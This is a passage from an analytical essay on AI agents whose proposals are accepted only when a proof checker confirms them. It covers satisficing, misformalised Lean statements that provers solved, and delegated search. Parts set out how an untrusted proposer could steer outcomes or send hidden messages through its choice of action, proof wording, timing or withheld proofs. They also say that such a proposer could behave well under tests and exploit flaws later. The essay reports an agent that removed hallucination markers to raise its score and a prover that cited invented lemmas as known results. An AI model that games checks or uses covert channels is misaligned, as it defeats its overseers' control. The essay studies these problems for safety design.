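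A bounded score does not limit the harm either, because the bound applies only to the formula's output and not to losses the formula leaves out. If a schedule floods a cellar that the model omits, it could score 0.9 out of a possible 1 while its true value on the same scale is −50, an error of 50.9.

The footnote offers much less reassurance against a proposer with its own aims, because the proposer's preferences create optimisation pressure and may have no upper limit. A pass mark puts less pressure on the formula than a strict maximum, but it lets the proposer pursue those preferences across all accepted actions. If the agent took only the action with the provably highest score, the proposer could choose only among ties, although the search would then put its full pressure on any error in the formula.

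Designers could also try to satisfy the proposer. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving an AI what it wants when its unintended desires are easy to fulfil. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum compares this with hunger. Most people would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies let them get food cooperatively. Satisfying the proposer could reduce its motive to game the checker, but only if the designers know what it wants and can easily provide it. Redwood Research considers this approach secondary to avoiding unintended motivations.

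### The debate over satisficing agents

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for behaviour that aims at an acceptable level instead of an optimum. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that satisficing is more than a way to approximate optimisation with less effort, because whether the agent has reached its target changes how it behaves. A proof-checking agent with a pass mark is a kind of satisficer, so general objections to satisficers are relevant to it.

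*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that a satisficer able to modify itself can easily meet its target by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser of U achieves at least as much expected U as a satisficer would, unless others penalise maximisers. Becoming one may also be simpler than working out a complicated plan.

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example. An agent with a target of 9 paperclips goes on a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it receives 8. If it wins, it can accept 9 or decline them and receive 10. As a satisficer it would accept the 9, so before the toss its expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its target. As a maximiser it would decline the 9, and its expected total would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9. It can therefore meet the target only by becoming a maximiser. Another commenter replied that an agent that chooses a whole strategy in advance, rather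 than one move at a time, could plan to decline the 9 without rewriting itself.

Much of the remaining disagreement concerns definitions. One commenter proposed that a satisficer should maximise the expected value of min(paperclips, 9) rather than accept any plan with an expected total of at least 9. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected total of 10, so it passes a mark of 9, but the capped version gives it almost no value. Armstrong answered that the capped version is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. A proof-checking agent whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 rules out such gambles, but it still accepts any action whose expected utility reaches the mark.

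The argument applies even if the agent has no preference for becoming a maximiser. Since an action can include changes to the agent's own code, the proposer could submit "replace this agent with one that maximises EU", along with a proof that the replacement does at least as well as the fallback. If the formula is wrong, the replacement puts unlimited pressure on the error, and the pass mark does nothing to reduce it. As Arbital says of satisficers in general, the rule permits mild solutions but does not exclude extremely optimised ones.

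Commenters on Armstrong's post also complained that a satisficer is not well defined, because nothing determines what it does when several actions reach the target. In a proof-checking agent, the proposer decides. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that first bring the expected totals of several measures within a target range, then use performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of doing so. This works when the designers trust the component that makes the choice. If an untrusted proposer makes it, the safety criteria constrain it only where the checker requires a proof about them, which makes them part of the formal goal. An alternative is to draw the action at random from a trusted distribution, as quantilizers do, so that the proposer does not choose it.

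### When a higher pass mark helps

Raising the pass mark removes actions from the accepted set. The share of accepted actions that are harmful falls if the higher mark removes a larger proportion of the harmful actions than of the harmless ones, and rises if it removes a smaller proportion.

In the earlier example, 4,096 schedules beat the fallback's score of 0.5, and eight of them damage the omitted pipe. If all eight score 0.55, a pass mark of 0.6 eliminates them. But if they drain the tank in sharp bursts and score above 0.9 in the model, along with 16 harmless schedules, a pass mark of 0.9 leaves those 24. A random draw then damages the pipe one time in three instead of one time in 512, so by demanding more evidence of a good outcome, the designers have made damage about 170 times as likely.

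With normal, independent errors, raising the mark helps against both a neutral selector and a hostile one. In the earlier example, the worst of 1,000 passing actions has an expected V of −1.1 at a mark of 2, −0.14 at 4 and 2.8 at 10. But at a mark of 10, only about one random draw in 1.3 trillion passes. The designers are therefore relying on errors staying normal and independent in cases that no ordinary sample contains, which they cannot confirm by testing familiar actions.

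This gives some reason to set the mark near a level that familiar good actions reach. If the engineer who used to run the tank by hand scored 0.8 in the same model, a mark of 0.8 excludes many poor schedules without requiring an unusual one. A mark of 0.99 can pass only schedules that are far better than the engineer's or that the model overrates. The lower mark ensures that some familiar schedules can pass, but the proposer can still submit an unfamiliar one.

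In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a formal case for limiting optimisation. They study agents that maximise an imperfect proxy for the designers' true reward, where the proxy scores outcomes rather than the actions that led to them. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The first is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designers' preferences. The second is the best expected true reward from perfectly optimising a reward function chosen without that information. The second can be far lower, because an incompetent robot does little more than fall over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal reshapes the world to achieve it.

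Under their conditions, virtually any such proxy leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractical amount of information about their preferences. Random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. Their setting allows ties between outcomes, so it includes an agent that maximises its chance of passing when the proxy gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The catastrophe result does not directly apply to an agent that accepts any sufficient chance of passing, because that agent is not a maximiser. But choosing at random among actions that pass is also different from acting at random, since passing may itself take considerable competence.

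If no action can be proved to reach the pass mark, the agent uses its fallback every time. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* finds a related problem in agents that learn by trial and error, which never stop exploring when the satisfaction level is too high. A proposer could likewise keep searching indefinitely, and the checker would accept only proofs that exploit a fault in it.

A higher mark always reduces the proposer's freedom. Cutting the accepted set from 4,096 schedules to 24 reduces the number of bits needed to single out one schedule from 12 to about 4.6. But in the tank example, the same cut also reduces the number of bits needed to pick a harmful schedule from nine to 1.6, so even a proposer that can barely search, or has no aims of its own, becomes likely to do damage.

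## What strong search has done with imperfect formal goals

Since 2025, AI provers have searched for Lean proofs of hundreds of open mathematical problems. The formal goal is a Lean statement, the intended goal is the question a mathematician meant to ask, and Lean's kernel is the checker. Mathematicians call a mismatch between the two goals a misformalisation. Provers have several times returned valid proofs of misformalised statements, which gives some evidence of what strong search does with a flawed goal.

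### A missing condition in Erdős problem 124

The best-known case concerns a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős asked about sums of powers. Take several different whole numbers d₁, ..., dᵣ, each at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + ... + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 only just meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of a given base used at most once. Its difficulty depends on whether 1, the zeroth power of every base, counts as a power.

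In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a prover built by Harmonic, on a Lean statement that did count it. Aristotle found a proof within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem a consequence of a known result called Brown's criterion. By this criterion, if an endless, increasing list of whole numbers starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list.

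The powers in Erdős's question pass this test. Let M be one of them. For each base d, the powers of d below M add up to at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition on the bases, these totals add up to at least M − 1, so M exceeds the sum of the smaller powers by at most 1. If 1 does not count as a power, the list for bases 3, 4 and 7 starts at 3 and fails the test at that first entry.

People noticed the difference by comparing the statement with Erdős's papers. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether the result was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the statement was correct. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, explained that Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle had solved the easy one, which appears in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. The harder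 one is in the original 1996 paper, which Erdős wrote with Burr, Graham and Li, and the proof appears to leave it open.

It is still unclear what Erdős intended. Bloom thinks he may have meant the hard version and miswritten it in 1997, but calls this pure speculation. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors overlooked it.

The Lean statement also contained an unrelated mistake, an unintended extra hypothesis, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the Google DeepMind repository the statement came from. Aristotle's proof did not use this hypothesis. A proof that used it would have been equally valid but would have settled less than the easy version.

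### Ambiguous and mistranslated statements

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran a prover called AlphaProof Nexus on Lean statements of 353 open Erdős problems (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, May 2026). It solved nine, and after each success experts compared the Lean statement with the original conjecture.

Two of the nine depended on the meaning of "density". Problem 125 is whether the set of numbers a + b has positive density, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only those digits in base 4. The Lean version used natural density, which is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set. If the share kept swinging between 10% and 30%, the limit would not exist, and the statement that the set has positive natural density would be false. Its lower density, the lowest level that the share keeps approaching,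 would still be 10%. A proof that rules out positive natural density can therefore leave open whether the lower density is positive.

The prover first solved problems 125 and 741(i) using natural density. Mathematicians then changed 125 to lower density and 741(i) to upper density, and the prover solved the corrected versions too, so its success had not depended on the ambiguity.

Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green is whether two classes of functions on an abelian group are the same. The prover settled a version in which the functions take real values, but Green told the researchers that he had meant complex values. The prover could not immediately solve the intended problem. Numerical calculations suggested a counterexample in the group with three elements. The researchers wrote a Lean statement that it was a counterexample, and the prover proved the statement.

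Sometimes the search itself has revealed the flaw. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give connected points different colours. Erdős problem 918 asks for an infinite graph in which every subgraph of a certain size has a countable chromatic number. In one paper, Erdős allows this number to be finite or countably infinite, but in another he appears to require it to be countably infinite. No graph satisfies the stricter version if all subgraphs count, because a subgraph with no connections needs only one colour. The prover AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the stricter version even when only induced subgraphs counted, which keep every connection between their points. Such discoveries led the maintainers to adopt the weaker wording.

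Maintainers and contributors have corrected 291 misformalisations in the repository. *Formal Conjectures* traces 252 of them, or 87%, to the translation into Lean. Another 23 came from conventions the source left unstated, and 16 from errors in the source itself. In one typical translation error, a definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial also has infinitely many zero coefficients above its highest power, and zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any claim about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true.

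Another error would have let the prover choose what the question meant. Some problems require a value as well as a proof that it is correct. If the Lean file leaves the right-hand side of "1/2 × 2 =" blank, a prover can fill in the fraction 1, and Lean calculates with fractions. It can also fill in the natural number 0, and Lean then uses whole-number division, which rounds 1/2 down to 0. Both answers have valid proofs. The repository now specifies the kind of number before the prover supplies a value.

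### Lean code that proves less than the paper

A Lean statement can be exactly what its writer meant and still mislead readers about what Lean has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, warns readers to run certain tests before relying on AI-generated code, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically for these papers.

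Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a social network for mathematicians. For example, paper 194 is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code corresponds to the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results. The error arises only if a reader assumes that Lean checked the whole paper because it accepted the code.

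OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026 needs the same care. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. But the accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many.

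Using a statement someone else wrote beforehand avoids much of this difficulty. *Formal Conjectures* already contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture, about polynomial maps, and the Hopf problem, about the six-dimensional sphere. When mathematicians announced solutions to both in 2026, formal proofs of those statements confirmed the solutions. OpenAI also used the repository's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, with only minor technical changes, when it proved that solutions of the forced equations can blow up in finite time. The writer of an existing statement cannot have adjusted it to suit the proof, though the statement can still be wrong.

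### What verified software is verified to do

Software specifications raise the same problem, and most users never read them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with researchers at the company Theorem, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes at 239 fuzz-test entry points. A fuzz test feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, and an entry point is the small program that passes those inputs to the library.

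| What a user may assume | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|
| The library gives correct results | Its test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion |
| All of the library's functions are safe | The guarantee applies to 239 entry points and the code they run |
| Any input is safe | The guarantee applies to inputs under 64 MB |
| The guarantee holds on the user's own computer | It holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux |

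This specification was stated correctly, but it is narrower than the phrase "formally verified" may suggest. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, unless a test program contained an assertion about the picture. The proofs are still valuable, since attackers commonly use crashes and memory errors to get into systems, and Anthropic reports that the work uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

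Experts can overstate a result too. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, presented the compression library lean-zip as proved correct "For every possible input". That description leaves out the size limit and the unverified archive reader that *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes.

Reviewers can also miss weak specifications even when they look for them. *Intent Formalization* discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The specification should also have required the result to contain every element found in both lists.

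An automated test found this mistake. It takes examples with known correct outputs, alters those outputs, and measures how many altered outputs the specification rejects. Across the evaluation, the test found three specifications that the reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors. These counts do not measure how common weak specifications are in ordinary use.

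*Intent Formalization* also cites an experiment on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Conditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an older tool had missed. The models were of GPT-4's generation, so newer ones may do better, but a condition can be true of correct code and still fail to rule out most faulty code.

### When the searcher can change the check

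A proof checker at least prevents the proposer from raising its score by altering the measurement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that do well in tests, without the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would require. The agent sometimes hallucinated, reporting that it had used a tool when it had not. The researchers used markers in its output to detect this and gave it the task of hallucinating less. In an example of causal Goodhart, one version removed the markers, which raised its score without solving the problem.

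AlphaProof Nexus used language models to rank its unfinished proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and used Lean to decide whether a proof was complete. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-ranked attempts on a sample of problems the system had failed to solve. The prover had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when explicitly instructed not to. Other attempts relied on unproved lemmas that the prover had made up but described as known results. Despite their high rankings, Lean could not accept these attempts as finished proofs.

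This protection depends on how strictly the checking program defines a proof. Lean has a command called native_decide that relies on the compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. *h1* (2026), which describes another Lean prover, excluded 35 accepted proofs across nine runs because they used this command.

### Telling honest errors from selection towards them

An honest formalisation error is a mistake that somebody makes in the formal goal without regard to what the proposer can prove. Selection towards errors occurs when flawed statements make up a larger share of the statements proved than of those attempted. A prover with no aims of its own can cause this, because flawed statements are often easier to prove. Tao counts problems with a technical flaw in their description among the easy problems for automated tools.

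Let f be the share of statements that are flawed, p_F the chance that the prover succeeds on a flawed statement, and p_S its chance on a faithful one. The share of successes that are flawed is then

f × p_F / (f × p_F + (1 − f) × p_S)

If p_F and p_S are equal, this share is f, and there is no selection. Suppose 3% of statements are flawed and the prover solves half of the flawed ones. The table shows how the share changes as the faithful statements get harder.

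| Chance of solving a faithful statement | Share of successes that are flawed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 2.5% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 94% |

AlphaProof Nexus solved about 2.5% of the Erdős problems it attempted. The less likely a prover is to achieve the intended goal, the more an accepted proof should make the designers suspect that the formal statement doesn't capture that goal. As in extremal Goodhart, demanding an unusual result favours cases where the formal goal differs from the intended one.

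The 3% figure comes from an audit in *Formal Conjectures* of 100 statements that were not open problems. The auditors found 14 unfaithful statements, which they regard as a lower bound. Seven had changed slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only those three could give a prover credit for an easier theorem. If a prover can also earn credit by disproving a statement, some of the four unprovable ones become easy ways to earn it too.

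The same repository shows signs of selection. Its maintainers regularly run AlphaProof and other provers on the statements, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the results "primarily reveals misformalizations". If "primarily" means more than half of the results, flawed statements are heavily over-represented compared with 14%. However, the 14% comes from a different set of statements, and the paper gives no count for "primarily".

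Other projects do not report how many of their proofs failed a review for misformalisation. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran their prover on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which an AI had translated into Lean. They report 44 proofs of conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly formalised and previously unproven. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) states that the review found no misformalisations among the 44. But the 44 appear to be the proofs that passed the review, in which case they cannot show how many others failed it.

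Adamczewski gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose language models, and the best model resolved 147. Adamczewski did not check the statements further, but expects that some are misformalised and that those are easier to resolve. Some of the apparent improvement from 44 to 147 may therefore come from flawed statements. Adamczewski rechecked the proofs with Comparator, which did not confirm the results on five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect. Comparator accepted two others that the first checker had rejected for lack of resources, which brought the total to 144.

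A direct test needs a fixed set of statements and a recorded result for each one, including the prover's failures. It also needs reviewers who judge whether each statement is faithful without knowing whether the prover solved it. At present, reviewers check statements most closely when they have just been proved, so they probably miss flaws in unsolved ones, which makes selection look stronger than it is. In the discussion of problem 124, Joseph Myers suggested running an AI on everything in *Formal Conjectures* and reporting all successes, failures and misformalised statements. That would supply most of the data, but nobody appears to have published the full comparison.

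Published totals are a poor substitute because they mix different kinds of result. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating the 13 results from a project that screened 700 "open" Erdős problems as a proof-success rate of 13 in 700. In a fixed set of 100 open problems from *Formal Conjectures*, 17 now count as solved, but three of them turned out to have solutions in older papers.

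Correcting each flawed statement and running the prover again would show whether its success depended on the flaw. The results from the few existing cases are mixed. AlphaProof Nexus solved both versions of problems 125 and 741(i), and *h1* reports proofs of two graph theory conjectures after its researchers corrected the statements. On Green's problem 57, the prover at first solved only the unintended version, and the Aristotle proof of problem 124 settles only the easier question. These cases are too few to estimate a rate, and people reported them because they were interesting.

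Neither comparison would show that a proposer was looking for flaws. Aristotle and AlphaProof Nexus received their statements from other people, and a search for any valid proof explains what they returned. To test for a preference for exploiting flaws, researchers could plant a flaw that allows a second proof, harder to find than the honest one. A prover that returns the first proof it finds would usually return the honest one, while a proposer with that preference would return the other more often. A proposer that detected the test could still return the honest proof every time and exploit the flaw later.

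## Choosing among valid proposals as a way to steer outcomes

A proposer that can get any of 4,096 valve schedules accepted has as much freedom as someone setting 12 on-off switches, because 2¹² is 4,096. In general, a choice from N options carries at most log₂ N bits. The water-tank controller therefore lets its proposer choose up to 12 bits a day, or 4,380 a year if the accepted set stays the same size.

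The proposer uses nine of its 12 bits a day to limit its choice to the eight schedules that damage the pipe. It keeps the other three bits because it can pick any of the eight.

### What the bits can do

The proposer can use the bits most directly by selecting an outcome. Suppose the designers care only about the water level at midnight, and the 4,096 schedules produce 16 different levels, each equally often. The proposer then has four bits of control over the level, and the other eight don't affect it.

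The bits can also carry a message. Anyone who watches the valve sees which schedule ran, and a reader who knows the code can translate it. A character from a 32-character alphabet takes five bits, so a year of schedules can spell out 876 characters, about a long paragraph. Unlike steering the water, sending a message requires such a reader, who could be a person or a later system, such as a new controller that receives the old valve records as data.

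The proposer also chooses the proof, the moment of its reply and whether to reply at all.

| Choice | Number of options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which schedule to propose | 4,096 | 12 |
| How to order 20 proof lines that do not depend on one another | 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 61 |
| In which second of a one-hour window to reply | 3,600 | 11.8 |
| Whether to reply, when only one proposal could pass | 2 | 1 |

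When choices are independent, their options multiply, so their bits add. Each day, the choice of schedule gives 12 bits, the order of the proof's lines gives 61, and the timing gives 11.8, for a total of about 85. Only the 12 bits from the schedule affect the valve, provided the agent always starts the schedule at the same time. Deleting each proof after the check removes the bits from line order, and reporting after a fixed delay removes those from timing. The proposer can also submit nothing, which adds very little to its options when 4,096 proposals could pass but is its only alternative when just one could.

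The number of valid proofs has no limit, because a proof can include correct lines that it doesn't need. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that checkers have accepted three Lean versions of the same five theorems about prime numbers. The first has about 17 million lines, and two rewritten editions have about 300,000 and 76,000. If one line in a hundred of the longest version had a single equally valid alternative, the choice of proof could carry 170,000 bits, the same amount as 39 years of valve schedules. There is no sign that anyone used this capacity.

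### From a talking oracle to a single bit

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, follows two characters who reduce an AI's output to almost nothing. Alice wants to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, because she thinks it is obviously safer than one that acts in the world. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well its designers can give it the goal of only answering questions, which is hard to formalise. He adds that an oracle is less useful than an AI that acts, unless somebody asks it how to build one, which would remove its safety advantage.

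To close off the AI's channels of influence, Alice puts its computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on currents in the computer's circuits, which the AI might learn to exploit. She adds three layers of simulation and keeps the AI ignorant of its hardware, but Bob says it can still manipulate the people who read its answers. She proposes not telling it about humans, but he thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits and, when Bob raises the problem of timing, controls when they are sent.

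With so few bits, the choice of question matters. Alice would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. She thinks she can trust the answer because the AI can't coordinate with future AIs. Bob insists that it can, and that its answer could therefore steer the world towards a hostile AI.

In Alice's final design, the AI outputs proofs of theorems people have fixed in advance, using the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. A verifier reads each proof and outputs 1 or 0, and then thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this complete system "might actually work", but says it is now useless.

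The policy question and the theorem question can both produce a one-bit answer, but the AI has less control over the answer to the second. It can recommend either policy, whatever the truth, but it can produce a 1 about a theorem only if a valid proof exists. A 1 is therefore reliable if the verifier is sound. The AI may withhold a proof, however, so a 0 doesn't show that none exists.

Asking repeated questions gives some of the control back. In a comment below the dialogue, a reader compares the box to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a formula true. People could recover a whole solution one digit at a time by asking whether a solution starts with 1, whether one starts with 0, and so on. This works as intended if the AI always tries its best to answer.

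Suppose instead that the AI withholds some proofs. The formula "x or y" has three solutions: both true, only x true, and only y true. The designers ask for a proof that some solution has x true, and the AI returns nothing. They then ask for a proof that some solution has x false, and it supplies one. They conclude that y must be true, so the AI has steered them to the third solution. Paul Christiano's procedure for extracting an answer aims to remove the AI's choice among solutions.

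### What the answer about the Riemann hypothesis has been worth

Alice's example of a useful question is whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. The hypothesis implies that the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. Bob asks how the answer would save the world, and Alice says such a box could advance mathematics beyond what humans could do in two hundred years.

Bob replies that his own field, the mathematics of AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would gain perhaps a week or a month. Most of its researchers' work is thinking up theorems, and when they know exactly which theorem they want, they almost always also know whether it is provable.

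The example is no longer hypothetical. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof a day later. Several programs had checked the proof, including two with formal proofs of their own soundness. Unlike Alice's box, Alpöge released the proof as well as the answer, but the value of each can still be assessed separately.

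The answer alone settles a large body of conditional work. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, according to the mathematician Abhishek Saha, quoted in plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, and those results no longer need the assumption. The five theorems also cover the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions. Kevin Buzzard says in the same collection that fast tests for whether a number is prime already seemed to work, and that mathematicians knew they did if the generalised hypothesis was true. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects no "magical new technology" from the result, though people sometimes find uses for mathematical discoveries much later.

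According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true and were not surprised when it was confirmed. Someone already 99% sure that it was provable would learn only log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits, from a 1.

The date was much more surprising. Williams reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. For them, a proof in November carried at least 3.3 bits of information, so most of what people learned from the answer was about AI rather than primes.

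This suggests that a single bit from the box could warn of dangerously advanced AI, a use Bob does not consider. After the announcement, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". However, Williams notes that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the warning could be a false alarm. A hostile proposer could also find the proof and return nothing, so that no warning comes.

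Many mathematicians wanted an explanation more than an answer. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a common view among them that proofs have always been a proxy for human understanding, and are a worse proxy when AI can produce them without that understanding. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) goes further and argues that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight.

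Alice's thermite would have made an explanation impossible. Because Alpöge released the proof, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, could post the shorter editions five days later. By then, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with AI help, though its argument still rests on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. It is too early to say whether the ideas will help elsewhere in mathematics. If they do, the benefit will have come from the proof, which is also the output that allows the most free choices.

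By Bob's standard, the Riemann hypothesis supports his verdict, apart from its value as a warning. His argument is weaker where people know exactly which theorem they need, as with the proofs Claude wrote for 123 software libraries. Someone who already has a program benefits from learning that it cannot crash on certain inputs, even if nobody reads the proof.

The post *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* tries to refute the claim that mathematical provers would not help with AI safety at all. It estimates that only two or three of its listed uses would be practical with the systems people build before a technological singularity. A critic found only one of the uses plausible, and that one would require a formal definition of "helpful, harmless, and honest". This requirement supports Bob's point that most of the work lies in deciding what to prove.

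### Subliminal channels and unique outputs

Cryptographers have studied the same kind of freedom since the 1980s. *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) showed that a sender can hide information in a message that an inspector reads and approves. The problem came from plans to verify a nuclear test ban. Monitoring equipment would send authenticated messages out of a host country, and the host would decrypt each one to confirm that it contained only what both sides had agreed to.

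*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest version. Suppose each message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever one arrives, finds the expected text and approves it. A receiver who can tell the two forms apart learns one extra bit. Simmons remarks that the host is technically right that the message hides nothing, because the sender's choice of form carries the extra bit.

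The same accounting applies to digital signatures, numbers that show who sent a message. In the two schemes that Simmons examined, a signed message is about three times as long as the message alone. If the message has L bits, another L bits authenticate it and the last L are spare. In one of the schemes, each message has about 2ᴸ valid signatures, so by choosing among them the signer can send a hidden message of log₂ 2ᴸ = L bits, as long as the open one.

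In Simmons's earlier construction, every hidden bit reduced the protection against forgery by one bit. The signature schemes avoid this loss because the hidden message uses bits that would otherwise be wasted. According to Simmons, detecting the message is about as hard for an outsider as breaking the signature scheme. The cryptographer J. M. Pollard broke one of the two schemes within a week of Simmons's presentation, but that did not affect the general argument.

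The channel closes if every message has exactly one valid signature, because a single option carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Cryptographers later proved that such schemes withstand any subversion of the signing software that meets a basic undetectability requirement. They also showed that a tamper-proof intermediary can protect some other schemes by sanitising each signature before passing it on. Even with unique signatures, the signer can still delay or refuse to sign, so those choices need separate controls.

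Uniqueness is harder to arrange for actions than for signatures. A signature scheme can be designed mathematically so that each message has only one valid signature. The tank's designers would have to choose one of the 4,088 harmless schedules and write a formal goal that only it satisfies. Making that choice is much of the work they had hoped to leave to the proposer.

### Bits and stakes

The number of bits in a choice does not show how much depends on it. If only two schedules can pass on a given day, and one of them floods a cellar that the model omits, a single bit decides whether the cellar floods. The 61 bits in the line order of a proof have no effect if the controller deletes the proof unread. To judge the danger, the designers also need to know how much worse the worst accepted action is than the best, measured against their intended goal.

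The number of accepted schedules limits how much a proposer can raise a small risk. The worst of 4,096 schedules is at most 4,096 times as risky as the average schedule, because the average includes it. If a random draw from the accepted set has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, a hostile choice has a chance of at most about one in 244,000. Over a year of daily choices, the chance of a disaster is at most 0.15%.

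The yearly figure assumes that the average risk stays at one in a billion every day, whatever schedules ran before. But a proposer might spend a week filling the tank until almost any schedule on the eighth day would be dangerous. The designers would then have to compare whole sequences of schedules, and the factor for a year is 2⁴³⁸⁰, far too large to give a useful limit.

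## How much a self-interested searcher costs when the check is right

Even with no specification gap, residual choice can leave the designers with a worse action than the one they would have picked. Economists call this kind of arrangement delegation, in which a principal hands a search to an agent with other preferences, cannot pay the agent for good results, and can only accept or reject what it brings back. A competition regulator reviewing a merger is in this position, because the companies choose which of several possible mergers to propose.

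In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) study a principal who delegates a search to an agent, as the designers do here with the proposer. They prove that a principal who sets a suitable pass mark can expect at least half of what the same search would yield without delegation.

### The delegated search model

The proposer examines n candidates. Candidate i has value xᵢ ≥ 0 to the designers and yᵢ ≥ 0 to the proposer. Before the search, the designers announce which candidates they will accept. The proposer then submits one, and the designers see its value but not the other candidates. If they reject it, both sides get zero.

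The benchmark is E[M], where M is the largest of x₁, ..., xₙ. This is what the designers would get on average if they could see all n candidates and choose for themselves. A more elaborate exchange of messages would not help them. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that a single proposal followed by a yes or no can reproduce the outcome of any other mechanism in their model.

In a proof-checking agent, zero corresponds to the fallback and xᵢ to the improvement over it. A pass mark of T then turns the formal goal into

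EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)) + T

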